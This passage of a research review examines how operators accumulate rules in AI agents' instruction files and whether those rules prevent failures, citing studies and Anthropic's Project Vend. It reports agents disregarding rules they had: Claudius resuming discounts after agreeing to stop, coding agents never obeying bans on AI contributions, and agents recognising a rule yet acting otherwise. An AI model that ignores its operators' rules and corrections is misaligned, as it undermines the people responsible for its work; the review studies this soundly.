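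When people do return to an instruction file, they add more than they remove. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read 100 commits made after a file's creation and found that 66 added instructions, 32 altered existing ones and 19 deleted some. In the ten most-edited files that Mohsenimofidi and colleagues studied, 78 commits added instructions to existing sections and 23 removed instructions. Rule accretion is therefore a fair description of actively maintained files, but not of instruction files in general.

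The companies and projects that develop coding agents prune much more when they revise the agents' built-in instructions and tool descriptions from version to version. Across the agents in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), developers added 306,176 characters of this text and removed 263,685. A few large updates accounted for much of the change. One version of Claude Code replaced 18 tool descriptions with one tool for finding others, and cut the text of a request from 77,601 to 20,380 characters. The comparison is loose, because much of this text describes tools rather than laying down rules, but it shows that text written for agents can shrink when its maintainers have a reason to shorten it.

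### What leads people to add a rule

Practitioners often say they change rules to correct an agent's errors, but repository records show few changes made for that reason. In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 7,310 rules from 83 projects that used code editors built around a language model, and surveyed 99 practitioners. Of 1,540 changes to rules, 511 had enough context to show a reason. Of these, about 29% extended the agent's work to new parts of a project or new features of the editor, 26% supplied background knowledge, and 6.26% (32 changes) corrected an agent's errors. In the survey, however, 77.78% of practitioners named correcting errors as a reason for changing rules.

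Because the survey counts people and the repository analysis counts changes, a developer who made one correction and nine routine updates could truthfully tick both boxes in the survey, but only one of their ten changes would count as a correction in the repository analysis. Cai and colleagues suggest that errors are also easier to remember because they are frustrating. The repository figure may be too low as well, since a team might write "run the tests before committing" after a bad failure without mentioning the failure in the commit.

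The clearest sign of the habit is that 48.48% of surveyed developers said they add rules only when the agent makes mistakes. But respondents could choose several answers, and 71.72% said they have AI generate rules and then refine them. Fewer than 5% of invited developers gave a usable response, so those with strong views about rules may be overrepresented.

Cai and colleagues conclude that developers tend to correct errors by adding prohibitions. Of the 32 corrections, 22 added a rule, seven modified one and three deleted one. The evidence that the new rules were prohibitions is weaker, because the researchers identified corrections partly by wording such as "Do NOT". Only nine of the 511 changes removed a rule because it was obsolete or redundant.

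Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read the timing of edits as evidence against debugging. Someone repairing a faulty prompt would probably save several versions within an hour, but the typical gap was a day or more. They conclude that people update the files as new requirements and conventions come up. The gaps are evidence against rapid trial and error, but they are consistent with rule accretion, since an operator who adds a line whenever a new kind of mistake appears would also leave a day or more between edits.

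People may keep adding rules because the additions appear to work. Cai and colleagues used a language model to judge whether projects followed 160 rules before and after developers added or changed them. Average compliance rose from 49% to 72%. The rise could partly come from developers tidying the code by hand when they wrote the rules.

### A rule set that levelled off

In a small deployment at Microsoft, the growth of the instruction file tapered within a month. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty, 2026) describes a team that made rule accretion its official method. Whenever an accepted comment from a human reviewer pointed to a mistake that could recur, an engineer added a rule to a shared instruction file. The agents also checked their work against a list before submitting it.

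The file began with five general behavioural rules, such as asking before committing code. It held ten after one week, 16 after two, 18 after three and still 18 after four. The team's coding standards and checklist grew in much the same way. Seven of the 18 rules came from human reviewers, four from automated reviewers, four from the agents' own analysis and three from failures in production.

The number of rules levelled off because the team added new ones less often. The team refined existing rules but, on principle, did not remove them. When a rule about releasing resources clashed with a later exception, for instance, the team narrowed the older rule and kept both. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty attribute the slowdown in new rules to the rule set covering the most common error patterns, which is close to Schulz's explanation for universities.

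The paper also reports that nine kinds of error did not recur after the team wrote rules against them. It counts 74 chances for them to recur, but these come from only 11 working sessions, each counted once for every rule already in place. There was no comparison group without the rules. The slowdown is based on five weekly counts, and the last week had two sessions, so two quiet weeks could produce a similar pattern.

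### Compared with human rule books

Schulz found that a university created fewer new rules as its rule book grew. The Microsoft team's file followed that pattern, but Chakrabarti's much larger sample did not, since additions per commit rose slightly with file size. Schulz, however, counted new rules over time, and people could add as many instructions per commit as before and still add fewer per month if they changed the file less often.

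Age has a similar effect in both settings: experience made personnel rules at the German bank more stable, and older instructions in agents' files are less likely to be deleted. The causes may differ. March and his co-authors thought that Stanford's rule-makers left their own rules alone because they considered them sensible, whereas programmers delete their own instructions more readily than their colleagues' instructions. The time scales also differ greatly. Stanford's rule regimes lasted for decades, while much of the drop in an instruction's risk of deletion occurs within its first ten commits.

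Instruction files most resemble institutional rules in how they collapse and regrow. The regional water law grew slowly, shrank suddenly and then expanded again, much as instruction files do around a rewrite. At Stanford, removing old rules led to new ones. Similarly, 60% of the instructions that people restore to a file had been removed by a rewrite. Chakrabarti suspects that wholesale cuts remove some necessary rules, and the failures those rules prevented then return. Rewrites may account for so many of the disappearances because a single programmer can rewrite an instruction file in one commit.

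### From one agent to several

Nearly all of these files instruct coding agents, often a single agent at a time, so applying the results to multi-agent systems is an inference. Repository studies are poorly suited to testing that inference. *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Pérez and Gil-Borrás, 2026) looked for traces of eight working practices in 5,435 repositories, but had to leave out the use of parallel agents, which leaves no lasting trace in a project's history. Chakrabarti's findings also do not cover system prompts, which may contain the instructions for a particular role.

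None of these studies measures whether operators add roles the way they add rules. The study of the Microsoft deployment comes closest, since the deployment had 13 custom agent definitions and two agent interfaces that read the same instruction file. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty tracked the growth of the rules week by week, but give only a final count for the agent definitions.

Sharing an instruction file among agents could make it grow faster, because more agents produce more kinds of failure to write rules about. It could also make deleting rules riskier, because a rule written for one agent may matter to another. On the refund desk, R3 requires the refund agent to get approval for any payment above $200. A manager who deleted R3 to speed up refunds would also have to decide what to do with the reviewer.

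## Does an added rule prevent the next failure?

An agent may accept a correction in conversation and repeat the mistake a few days later. Anthropic saw this in the first phase of Project Vend, when a Claude agent named Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. An employee questioned why Claudius offered Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

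A written rule would carry such a correction into later sessions, and even a newly added agent would benefit from other agents' mistakes. This works only if the agent follows the rule and following it prevents the failure. Agents sometimes follow a rule and fail anyway.

### Procedures and a manager in Anthropic's shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did much better in its second phase, when weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic counts required procedures among the most useful changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering. Its prices and delivery times increased, but both became more realistic. Anthropic concluded that bureaucracy matters because procedures and checklists give workers an institutional memory of common mistakes.

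The procedure probably worked better than a general warning to be careful with money would have. A request for a new product is easy to recognise, so Claudius didn't have to judge whether the procedure applied. Following it also gave Claudius information it had lacked, such as what a tungsten cube costs.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a CEO agent named Seymour Cash, partly to stop the discounts and free items. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these usually cost a shop more than discounts. A 10% discount on a $20 item costs $2, whereas a full refund costs $20, so one extra refund can cancel out the savings from avoiding ten discounts. Seymour Cash denied over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

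Anthropic suspects that the shop may have made money in spite of its CEO, Cash. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, so Cash could add little to Claudius's judgement. When an engineer proposed fixing a price for onions to be bought in January, neither agent noticed that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The pricing procedure, by contrast, made Claudius consult something outside the model. Another new agent, Clothius, which handled merchandise, was more successful than Cash, and Anthropic attributes this partly to its clearly separate job.

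These results don't show how much the procedures contributed. Anthropic also replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave Claudius a web browser, customer records and a way to collect payment before ordering. The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, which could have reduced sales at a loss without any new rule. The customers, Anthropic's staff, were also tiring of haggling with Claudius.

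### Rules that had to pass a test

Experiments can isolate the effect of rules by keeping the model and its tools the same. Gao, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RIMRULE*, built a system that writes rules after failures, as an operator does, but tests each one. The system runs an agent on training questions that require tools and saves each failed attempt. A language model compares the failed attempt with a correct one, looks for the original mistake and proposes an if-then rule. The system then repeats the question with the rule in place and discards the rule if the agent does no better.

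One agent, for example, had to find the maternal grandfather of a medieval prince of Kiev. It searched for the grandfather directly and got an error. The resulting rule told agents to look up family relationships one at a time, in this case first the mother and then her father.

Many rules written this way overlap or are too specific. Gao and colleagues reduce them with a principle called minimum description length, which balances the length of the rule set against how well it corrects past failures. Their program tries to minimise this total:

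total = αL − [k ln p + (n − k) ln(1 − p)]

L is the combined length of the rules in symbols, and α sets how heavily length counts. The rules correct k of the n recorded failures, and p is the share corrected, k/n. The program starts with all the rules and considers deleting each one or widening it from a single tool to a category of tools. It makes a change only if the total falls.

Suppose the rules correct 80 of 100 failures, which makes the second part of the total 50.0. Deleting a rule ten symbols long leaves 79 failures corrected and raises that part to 51.4. If α is 0.1, the deletion lowers the length part by only 1.0, so the program keeps the rule. If another rule already corrects the same failure, deleting the duplicate does not raise the second part, so the program removes it. Testing every combination of rules is impossible, so the program checks one change at a time, although it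 can miss improvements that require several changes at once.

The table gives results for Llama 3.2, a small model, on two tool-use benchmarks, ToolHop and BFCL. Some test questions were a random sample, and others required tools that did not appear in training.

| Stage | ToolHop: rules | ToolHop: random questions | ToolHop: new tools | BFCL: rules | BFCL: random questions | BFCL: new tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
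| No rules | 0 | 26.5% | 35.1% | 0 | 50.1% | 45.0% |
| After writing rules | 72 | 27.6% | 42.1% | 151 | 54.8% | 47.6% |
| After reducing them | 67 | 31.1% | 43.1% | 121 | 56.6% | 48.5% |

Rules drawn from past failures therefore helped with questions the agent had never seen, and a smaller set helped more than a larger one. The method of reducing the set also mattered. When Gao and colleagues instead had a language model merge similar rules, accuracy on random questions was 27.5% on ToolHop and 52.1% on BFCL. On ToolHop this was no better than leaving the rules unmerged, and on BFCL it was worse. An operator who merges rules because their wording is similar, without testing the result, may make an instruction file less useful.

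The gains were modest, and even with the best rule set the agent failed more than two thirds of ToolHop's random questions. The method also needs a correct solution to learn from, which a shop manager responding to an angry email may not have. It gives the agent only a few relevant rules for each question, which avoids the loss of compliance that long lists can cause.

Testing can also improve on rules that people write by hand. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) presents RuleEvolve, a system that evolves coding rules automatically. On one benchmark, agents using its rules solved 46% of tasks, compared with 31% for agents using human-written rules, and used nearly 40% fewer tokens.

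### Whole instruction files on ordinary tasks

Most operators don't select rules this way, and the instruction files they write do little to help an agent succeed at ordinary programming tasks. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four combinations of coding agent and model on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from less well-known ones. The agents worked with no instruction file, with an agent-generated file or, on the 138 tasks, with the file written by the project's developers.

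Developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be due to chance. Files generated by agents lowered it by 0.5% on one set of tasks and 2% on the other, which could also be due to chance. Generated files raised the cost of running the agents by 20% or more, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

The agents generally followed their instructions. They used uv, a program for managing Python software, an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when the file did not. They also ran more tests and read more files. This extra work explains the higher cost, but it rarely turned a failure into a success.

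Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found a clearer benefit. They had Codex recreate 124 code changes from ten projects, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median time fell 28.6%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the median number of tokens the agent wrote fell 16.6%.

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Lulla and colleagues did not test whether the code was correct, although they inspected 50 results to check the agent had made a serious attempt. Faster runs don't necessarily cost less, because agents read far more text than they write. In their experiment, the median total token count rose by 1.3%, though the average fell by about 10%. Their tasks were limited to changes of at most 100 lines in five files, while Gloaguen and colleagues included much larger changes.

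Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, suggests that the choice of agent also matters, because a task too easy to show an effect with one agent may be just hard enough to show it with another. That may be part of the explanation, but Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex and found that its costs rose.

Khatri's own experiment points to a simpler explanation, that a file's effect on speed depends on its instructions. In one project, the file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per task without the warning and 2.44 times with it, and the average time per task fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. Instructions that steer an agent away from a slow step will save time, while instructions to run more tests will add time. This result covers only five tasks and could be due to chance, and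 in another project the agent took longer with its instructions than without them.

Neither agent in Khatri's experiment became measurably better at the tasks themselves. Claude Code passed 53.3% without the file and 55.6% with it, while Codex passed 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. With only 15 to 17 tasks per agent, the experiment could have missed a benefit of ten percentage points. Khatri also examined four failures in which the agent had come close to passing, and found that none came from a missing fact about the project. In one, the agent had written all the code to make a program run faster but had introduced a subtle bug, and a house rule would not have given it the skill to avoid that.

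These experiments are a harsh test for rules written after failures, because each rule targets a mistake that may come up in very few tasks. R2 would probably not raise the refund desk's score on a benchmark that counted correct refunds, because it protects against thieves and few customers are thieves.

### Failures with the rule already loaded

Once an operator has been adding rules for months, there may be few failures left for a new rule to prevent. *It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026), a field report from a two-person Japanese calligraphy business, covers a system of about a dozen specialised agent roles between February and July 2026. The business had long responded to mistakes by writing rules. It then had AI workers search about 4,000 recorded conversations for failures that had been caught, and classify each one. They first searched conversations containing words typical of corrections,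 then searched the rest to check that the choice of words had not distorted the result.

| What went wrong | Conversations chosen by keyword (795 failures) | All other conversations (1,118 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had no rule or fact to go by | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| It had the rule, but not the context that showed when to use it | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| It had both, but did not recognise that the rule applied | 78.9% | 79.2% |
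| It recognised the rule and did something else | 12.1% | 12.7% |

The report concludes that one more rule would address only a few percent of the problem. That is a reasonable inference for a business with a large rule book, but it is little evidence of whether the existing rules work. Suppose a rule applies on 1,000 occasions and cuts the agent's failure rate from 9% to 3%. It prevents 60 of 90 failures, and the other 30 all happen with the rule loaded. An investigator who looked only at those 30 would find no missing rules and might decide that the rule was useless.

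The business made a version of this mistake. It counted 19 occasions on which its agents redid work that the team had already settled, despite written rules against this. Its human operator caught 14 of them and automatic checks caught five, while the written rules caught none. The business explained in a correction added after publication that the count for written rules could only have been zero, because the search looked for messages in which the human corrected an agent, and when a rule works there is nothing to correct. An automatic check leaves a record each time it blocks something, so its successes are visible.

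The business has since recorded cases in which a written rule prompted an agent to catch its own mistake. It still prefers automatic checks, arguing that nobody can manage a safeguard whose effects they cannot see.

The report comes from one small business that used one family of models, and covers only the failures that somebody caught. The AI workers' labels are also unreliable, as only 44% were fully sound by the evidence the workers quoted. The distinction between failing to recognise a rule and overriding it is especially doubtful, but the share of failures attributed to a missing rule stayed near 1% when a stronger model rechecked a sample.

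An experiment can count the failures that rules prevent, which transcripts leave out. *TellOnce* (2026) measured how often coding agents respected preferences that users had expressed in earlier corrections. Agents met 31.6% of the applicable preferences with no rules and 55.0% with the full set of written rules, so the rules reduced violations by about a third. Compliance was almost the same, at 54.0%, when agents received only the relevant rules, but it reached 70.1% when software also checked their work as they went.

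### Replaying a failure without its rule

The most direct way to test a rule is to recreate the situation that led to it, with and without the rule. The calligraphy business did this in 192 replays of real failures, using a small, a medium and a leading model. The leading model repeated the failure in 9% of replays without the rule and 3% with it. If the business divided the replays evenly, each figure comes from 32 runs, so the difference is between three failures and one. According to the report, the direction of the result is more trustworthy than the numbers.

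Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, replayed five failures from a personal collection of documents and scripts that several agents edited daily. For each failure, the agent ran three times on a copy of the collection from just before the fix and three times on a copy with only the fix added.

Two of the five fixes were written rules, and neither had any visible effect. One required agents to read the newest entry in a log first, because an agent had quoted a decision that a later entry reversed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the newest entry in all six runs, with or without the rule. The other rule was against overestimating how long a task would take. The older Sonnet 4.5 overestimated by at least a factor of two in two of three runs without the rule and in two of three with it. Sonnet 5.5 never attempted this task, because another rule required it to put off inessential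 work when a deadline was near, and the old deadlines in the replay looked imminent.

The one clear success was a software check. In all three runs without it, agents that added a new skill (a set of instructions for a particular kind of task) failed to update the skill counts in other documents. With the check, the software rejected the work until the agent corrected the counts, which it did in both runs that attempted the task.

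Three runs are too few to show that a failure will not recur. The replays also used different models from the original runs, so they may not have reproduced whatever triggered the failures. But thirty runs took only ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so others could repeat the method on a larger scale.

A rule can only prevent a mistake that the agent would otherwise make, and different models make different mistakes. In Gao and colleagues' results on BFCL's random questions, Llama 3.2 gained 6.5 percentage points from rules based on its own failures, but only 2.3 from rules based on GPT-4o's. GPT-4o gained 4.8 points from its own rules and 4.0 from Llama's. On ToolHop, the source of the rules made almost no difference to Llama, while GPT-4o gained 2.2 points from its own rules and nothing from Llama's. A rule that helped last year's model may therefore help its replacement less.

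Whether a failure has recurred also depends on how narrowly it is defined. The Microsoft team described by Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty saw none of its nine kinds of error again, but these were narrow patterns, such as one particular mistake in a logical condition. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded 118 failures over six weeks and checked whether the same kind of failure happened again after the fix. Of the 47 with a known outcome, 39 recurred. Some of the fixes only corrected a document without adding a rule or check, so not every recurrence is evidence against adding rules. Out-of-date documentation was the most common problem. Each new check stopped one form of it, and another form appeared within one to nine days.

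### The kinds of rule that help

An agent may improve after an operator adds a rule even if the rule's content is irrelevant. In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents either expert-curated rules or randomly chosen ones. Both kinds raised performance by 13.8 percentage points on a subset of tasks chosen to reveal differences. An operator who adds a sensible rule and then sees better work could easily be wrong to credit the rule's content.

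When Zhang and colleagues tested rules one at a time, every rule that helped was a prohibition, such as not to restructure unrelated code, and every rule that hurt was a positive instruction, such as to follow the code style. Claudius's pricing procedure was also a positive instruction, but much more specific. "Follow code style" leaves the agent to work out what the style is and how much effort to put into it, and that effort doesn't raise its score on a benchmark that only checks whether the program works.

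Other evidence also favours specific rules. Zarzycki cites research in which rules naming concrete commands or file locations accounted for most of the gains from agents' skills. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty report that agents followed specific rules more reliably than general guidance, though this is one team's observation.

Agents have much more trouble with rules that require them to give up the task. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on open-source projects with policies on work done by AI. The agents partly complied with rules that added a step, such as disclosing AI help, but none obeyed a rule to withhold its contribution or to leave a particular step to a human.

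One reason is that the agents rarely read the policies. They opened the relevant file in only 12 of 347 runs. When the researchers quoted the disclosure rule to them, disclosure rose to 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 76% for GPT-5.5. Quoting the ban on AI contributions had much less effect, as GPT-5.5 withheld its work in only 10% of runs and the other three agents never did. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's troubles came from its training to be helpful, and the same training could make it hard for an agent to stop without submitting anything.

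At the refund desk, R1 is therefore the most promising of the five rules. It names a definite step, the agent can easily tell when to take it, and the order system supplies a fact the agent needs. R2 forbids one way of paying but still lets the agent complete the refund. R3 and R4 are less certain to work, because they require the agent to hold back what a customer is asking for, though R3 sets a clear threshold of $200.

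The manager will find it hard to tell from experience whether R3 works. Suppose the refund agent misreads a decimal point once in 2,000 refunds, and the desk pays 500 refunds a month. Even without the rule, about 78% of months would pass without that mistake.

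## What happens to compliance as rules pile up

An agent may follow a rule less reliably as part of a long list than on its own. Even if its reliability on each rule stays the same, every added rule is another one it could break. Researchers therefore measure both average compliance, the share of rules an agent obeys, and joint compliance, the share of its outputs that obey every rule.

Suppose an agent writes 100 replies under five rules and obeys each rule in 95 of them. Its average compliance is 95%, but its joint compliance, the share of replies that obey all five rules, depends on how the violations overlap. If the agent breaks all five rules in the same five replies, joint compliance is also 95%. If every violation is in a different reply, 25 replies break a rule and joint compliance is 75%.

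When slips are independent, so that breaking one rule makes breaking another neither more nor less likely, joint compliance follows a simple formula:

joint compliance = p^k

Here p is the chance of obeying any one rule and k is the number of rules. The table applies the formula to short lists and to two lengths from Chakrabarti's instruction files. The median file has 39 rules, and about a tenth have 131 or more.

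| Number of rules | Each rule obeyed 95% of the time | 99% of the time | 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 39 | 14% | 68% | 96% |
| 131 | 0.1% | 27% | 88% |

An operator watching one rule would struggle to tell 99% compliance from 99.9%, but with 131 rules that difference determines whether most replies break no rules at all. Joint compliance is a harsh measure because a reply with one misplaced comma counts the same as one that breaks ten rules. It suits rules such as R2 at the refund desk, where a single violation can send the whole payment to a thief.

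### How often models get everything right

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested how well 15 models wrote short texts under one to 12 constraints, such as using exactly three paragraphs or avoiding a certain letter. One program checked every constraint, and another removed combinations that no text could satisfy.

With eight constraints, the models met each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. That is about 70 times the rate expected if failures were independent (0.41^8, or about 0.08%), but well below the 41% expected if failures always fell on the same answers.

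Part of the gap comes from averaging very different models. Suppose one model obeys each rule 80% of the time and another never obeys any. Their average is 40%, and at that rate the formula predicts almost no faultless answers. But the first model gets all eight rules right in 17% of its answers. In Vasileva's experiment, the models' rates at eight constraints ranged from 12% to 80%. Applying the formula to each model separately and averaging the results predicts that about 1.5% of answers will be faultless.

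The rest of the gap suggests that failures also cluster within a model's answers. A text with the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that depends on the sentence count. Some combinations of constraints are easier than others. A model that refuses the task can also fail many constraints at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused in about half of the possible tasks they failed.

Failures cluster too weakly to prevent the collapse. The average correlation between pairs of constraints was 0.067, where 0 means no link and 1 means that the two always fail together. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Harada and colleagues that gives a cleaner comparison because its figures come from a single model. With ten instructions, GPT-4o followed each one 85% of the time and all ten 21% of the time, close to the 20% that the formula predicts.

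Multiplication is only half of the problem, because each constraint also becomes harder to meet as others join it. Vasileva found that average compliance across the models falls along this curve:

average compliance = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Each additional constraint thus leaves average compliance at about 92% of its previous level. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the experiment, met 98.4% of constraints when given one and 80.2% when given eight. The formula predicts that 88% of its answers would satisfy all eight constraints at the first rate, and 17% at the second. Most of the loss for this model therefore occurs because it becomes less reliable on each constraint.

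Asking models to plan before writing made no consistent difference. Letting them check and revise their answers, or giving them five attempts, allowed them to handle only one or two more constraints. Five attempts helped about two fifths as much as they would have if the attempts had been independent, because the models tended to repeat the same failure.

### Lists of up to 160 rules

Many instruction files contain far more than 12 rules. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules were always present, including a required closing sentence and a word-count range. The others required or banned particular words. A program scored 160 essays for each model at each number of rules, and the table shows the share of essays that broke no rules.

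| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 and 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

In these results, compliance also fell faster than a constant error rate per rule would predict. If Claude Sonnet 5 had handled each group of ten rules as well as the first ten, 77% of its essays would have been faultless with 40 rules. Only 23.8% were, even though most of the added rules concerned a single word and were easier than the five fixed ones.

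Eliav wrote the rules as plain text, a formatted list, continuous prose and a table. No layout prevented the collapse, and none was reliably best. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message changed average compliance at 160 rules by up to 8.7 percentage points, raising it for some models and lowering it for others. Gemini had unusual trouble with prose and tables, often producing only a fragment that looked like its own check of the rules instead of an essay.

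Kutomanov objects that such experiments cannot separate a model's limits from the difficulty of the task. All the rules apply to the same text, so each one leaves fewer ways to satisfy the others. For example, two models kept lines of code to 79 characters in 97% and 99% of cases when that was the only rule, but in 2% and 20% when five more style rules were added. A human programmer would also find it harder to keep lines short while following other rules about names and layout.

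Kutomanov's own test removes this overlap. It gives a model a list of meaningless text and a table of word replacements to make. Each replacement has one right answer and does not affect the rest. GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 or 38 replacement rules while making 95% of replacements correctly. Compliance therefore falls as the number of rules grows, even when they don't compete for the same text.

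The capacity of 37 rules is based on average compliance. If each rule came up once in a text and errors were independent, the model would complete only 15% of texts without a mistake. Kutomanov tested just one small model, which OpenAI released in July 2024, so 37 is not a limit for current agents.

Repeating instructions can help when a model has the rules but loses track of them. Kutomanov cites an experiment in which users added requirements over conversations of up to 20 turns. Repeating all the requirements at the end raised the share that models met by an average of 22.3 percentage points. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports that formatting compliance fell by 2% to 21% when models had another task to do, and that a more prominent instruction with a reminder brought it back to 90–100%.

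The reminder became unreliable when the prompt contained several constraints, and joint compliance fell below 50% for one of the three models. The experiment changed the instruction's wording, emphasis and position together, so it doesn't show how much repetition alone contributed. At the refund desk, repeating R2 just before payment might help, but repeating the whole file would leave the agent with the same number of rules to satisfy.

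### One rule in a long instruction file

The most direct test of coding agents' instruction files found no harm from length. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The file included an instruction to begin every function (a named block of code) with a comment containing the word "tracked". Agents never added this comment without the instruction, so its presence clearly showed compliance.

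McMillan kept this rule the same and varied the rest of the file. Agents followed it in 60.0% of functions with a 25-line file, 65.2% with 100 lines, 67.7% with 250 and 64.0% with 500. Neither file length nor a second file with a contradictory instruction had a detectable effect. The evidence favours no effect by about ten to one for length and almost twenty to one for the contradiction. Moving the rule within the file or spreading instructions over several files had no detectable effect either, but for these two changes the experiment could not exclude an effect smaller than about six percentage points.

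McMillan's agents followed this rule about as often in files above Anthropic's recommended limit of 200 lines as in shorter ones, which is evidence against the idea that every extra line makes agents less likely to follow every rule. But McMillan scored only this one simple rule, not the other instructions in the file. An agent could follow each of 39 rules 64% of the time in both short and long files and still almost never follow all of them at once.

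Failures also accumulate when one rule applies many times, as the comment rule did. In 756 of the 1,150 main sessions that had an instruction file, at least one function lacked the comment. Two of the five tasks needed only about one function each and can account for at most 82 of those 756 sessions. In the other three tasks, which averaged 15 to 17.5 functions, the agent therefore broke the rule at least once in about 98% of sessions.

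Compliance tended to fall as the agent wrote more code. The odds of including the comment dropped by an average of 5.6% with each additional function. At that rate, compliance would fall from 70% to about 57% over ten functions. McMillan noticed the decline only while analysing the data, and it was uneven, strong in one task and absent on average in another. The task mattered most. Agents followed the rule in 84.4% of functions when building a button but only 45.1% when reorganizing an existing sidebar.

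### Newer models

These experiments don't cover the leading models of late 2026. The newest models Eliav tested were Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, while Vasileva's included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. McMillan also tested Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Opus 4.7 included the comment in about 82% of the functions it wrote, but it ran on a later version of Claude Code, so the result may not be due to the model alone.

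Progress so far suggests that newer models will cope with longer lists of rules. In Vasileva's experiment, joint compliance fell below 50% at two constraints for GPT-5.2, three for GPT-5.4 Pro and seven for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 did so at three constraints and Opus 4.7 at six, although Opus 4.7 had four times as much room to write its answer. That extra room alone moved it from tenth to second place among the 15 models, so part of the apparent difference between models comes from the test settings.

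Better models can follow many more rules before joint compliance collapses. If a model improves from 99% to 99.9% compliance on each rule, its joint compliance with 39 rules rises from 68% to 96%. Operators could easily cancel that gain by writing longer rule files.

### Rules that apply only sometimes

In most synthetic tests, every rule applies to every answer, whereas a case in an agent's work may involve only some of the rules. At the refund desk, when a customer reports a faulty $30 kettle a week after delivery, R1 and R2 apply, and R3 to R5 require no action. If only m of the k rules apply to a case, the agent has m chances to omit a required action.

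It could also apply a rule that doesn't belong. With f as the chance of wrongly applying any one of the remaining rules, and with independent errors, the formula becomes:

joint compliance = p^m × (1 − f)^(k−m)

If only four rules in a file of 39 apply, and the agent follows each of those 95% of the time and wrongly applies each of the others 0.5% of the time, joint compliance is 68%. If all 39 rules applied, it would be 14%. A long file of rarely needed rules can therefore work much better than a long file of rules that always apply, as long as the agent recognises which rules matter, which the calligraphy business's agents often failed to do.

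Kutomanov's word-replacement results offer some support for this. When a text had eight different words and rules for all eight, GPT-4o mini made about half the replacements correctly. When the text had 64 different words but still only eight rules, so that most of it needed no change, the model made almost all the replacements correctly, even though the text was longer.

Rules for business writing are closer to real instructions than bans on particular letters are. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts with up to 20 rules. Compliance fluctuated as the number of rules rose from seven to 15, then fell for nearly all the models. Difficulty also depended heavily on the rule, as models almost always avoided contradictions and kept sentences short but had trouble reaching a set reading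 level and avoiding unsupported superlatives.

A few difficult rules can greatly reduce the chance that a model follows every rule at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the 21 rules in the collection 93% of the time on average. Multiplying its rates for all 21 gives a 17% chance of following them all, but leaving out the five it followed least often raises that to 82%. An operator with a similar file would gain more by fixing those five rules than by deleting a dozen easy ones. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, and the models may have followed some of the easy rules even without being told to. GPT-4o mini judged compliance with the more subjective rules, and it agreed with human reviewers less often than they agreed with each other.

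Instructions from real agent applications are hard to follow in full. Kutomanov describes AgentIF, a benchmark whose prompts combine agents' system prompts with users' requests and contain an average of 11.9 constraints, some of them conditional. Even the best model followed fewer than 30% of the prompts completely. Under the simple formula, that corresponds to obeying each constraint about 90% of the time. Agents can therefore break at least one rule on most prompts, even with far fewer rules than the median instruction file contains.

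### Restaurants and overloaded agencies

People also break some rules more often than others because of features of the rules themselves. David Lehman, Bruce Cooil and Rangaraj Ramanujam studied these features using restaurant hygiene inspections. Most earlier researchers had looked for the cause in the organizations that broke the rules, according to Vanderbilt University's *Why some rules are meant to be broken* (2019). The three collected more than 80,000 observations of rules from over 1,000 inspections of 289 restaurants in Santa Monica, California, between 2007 and 2010, according to McIntire, the University of Virginia's business school.

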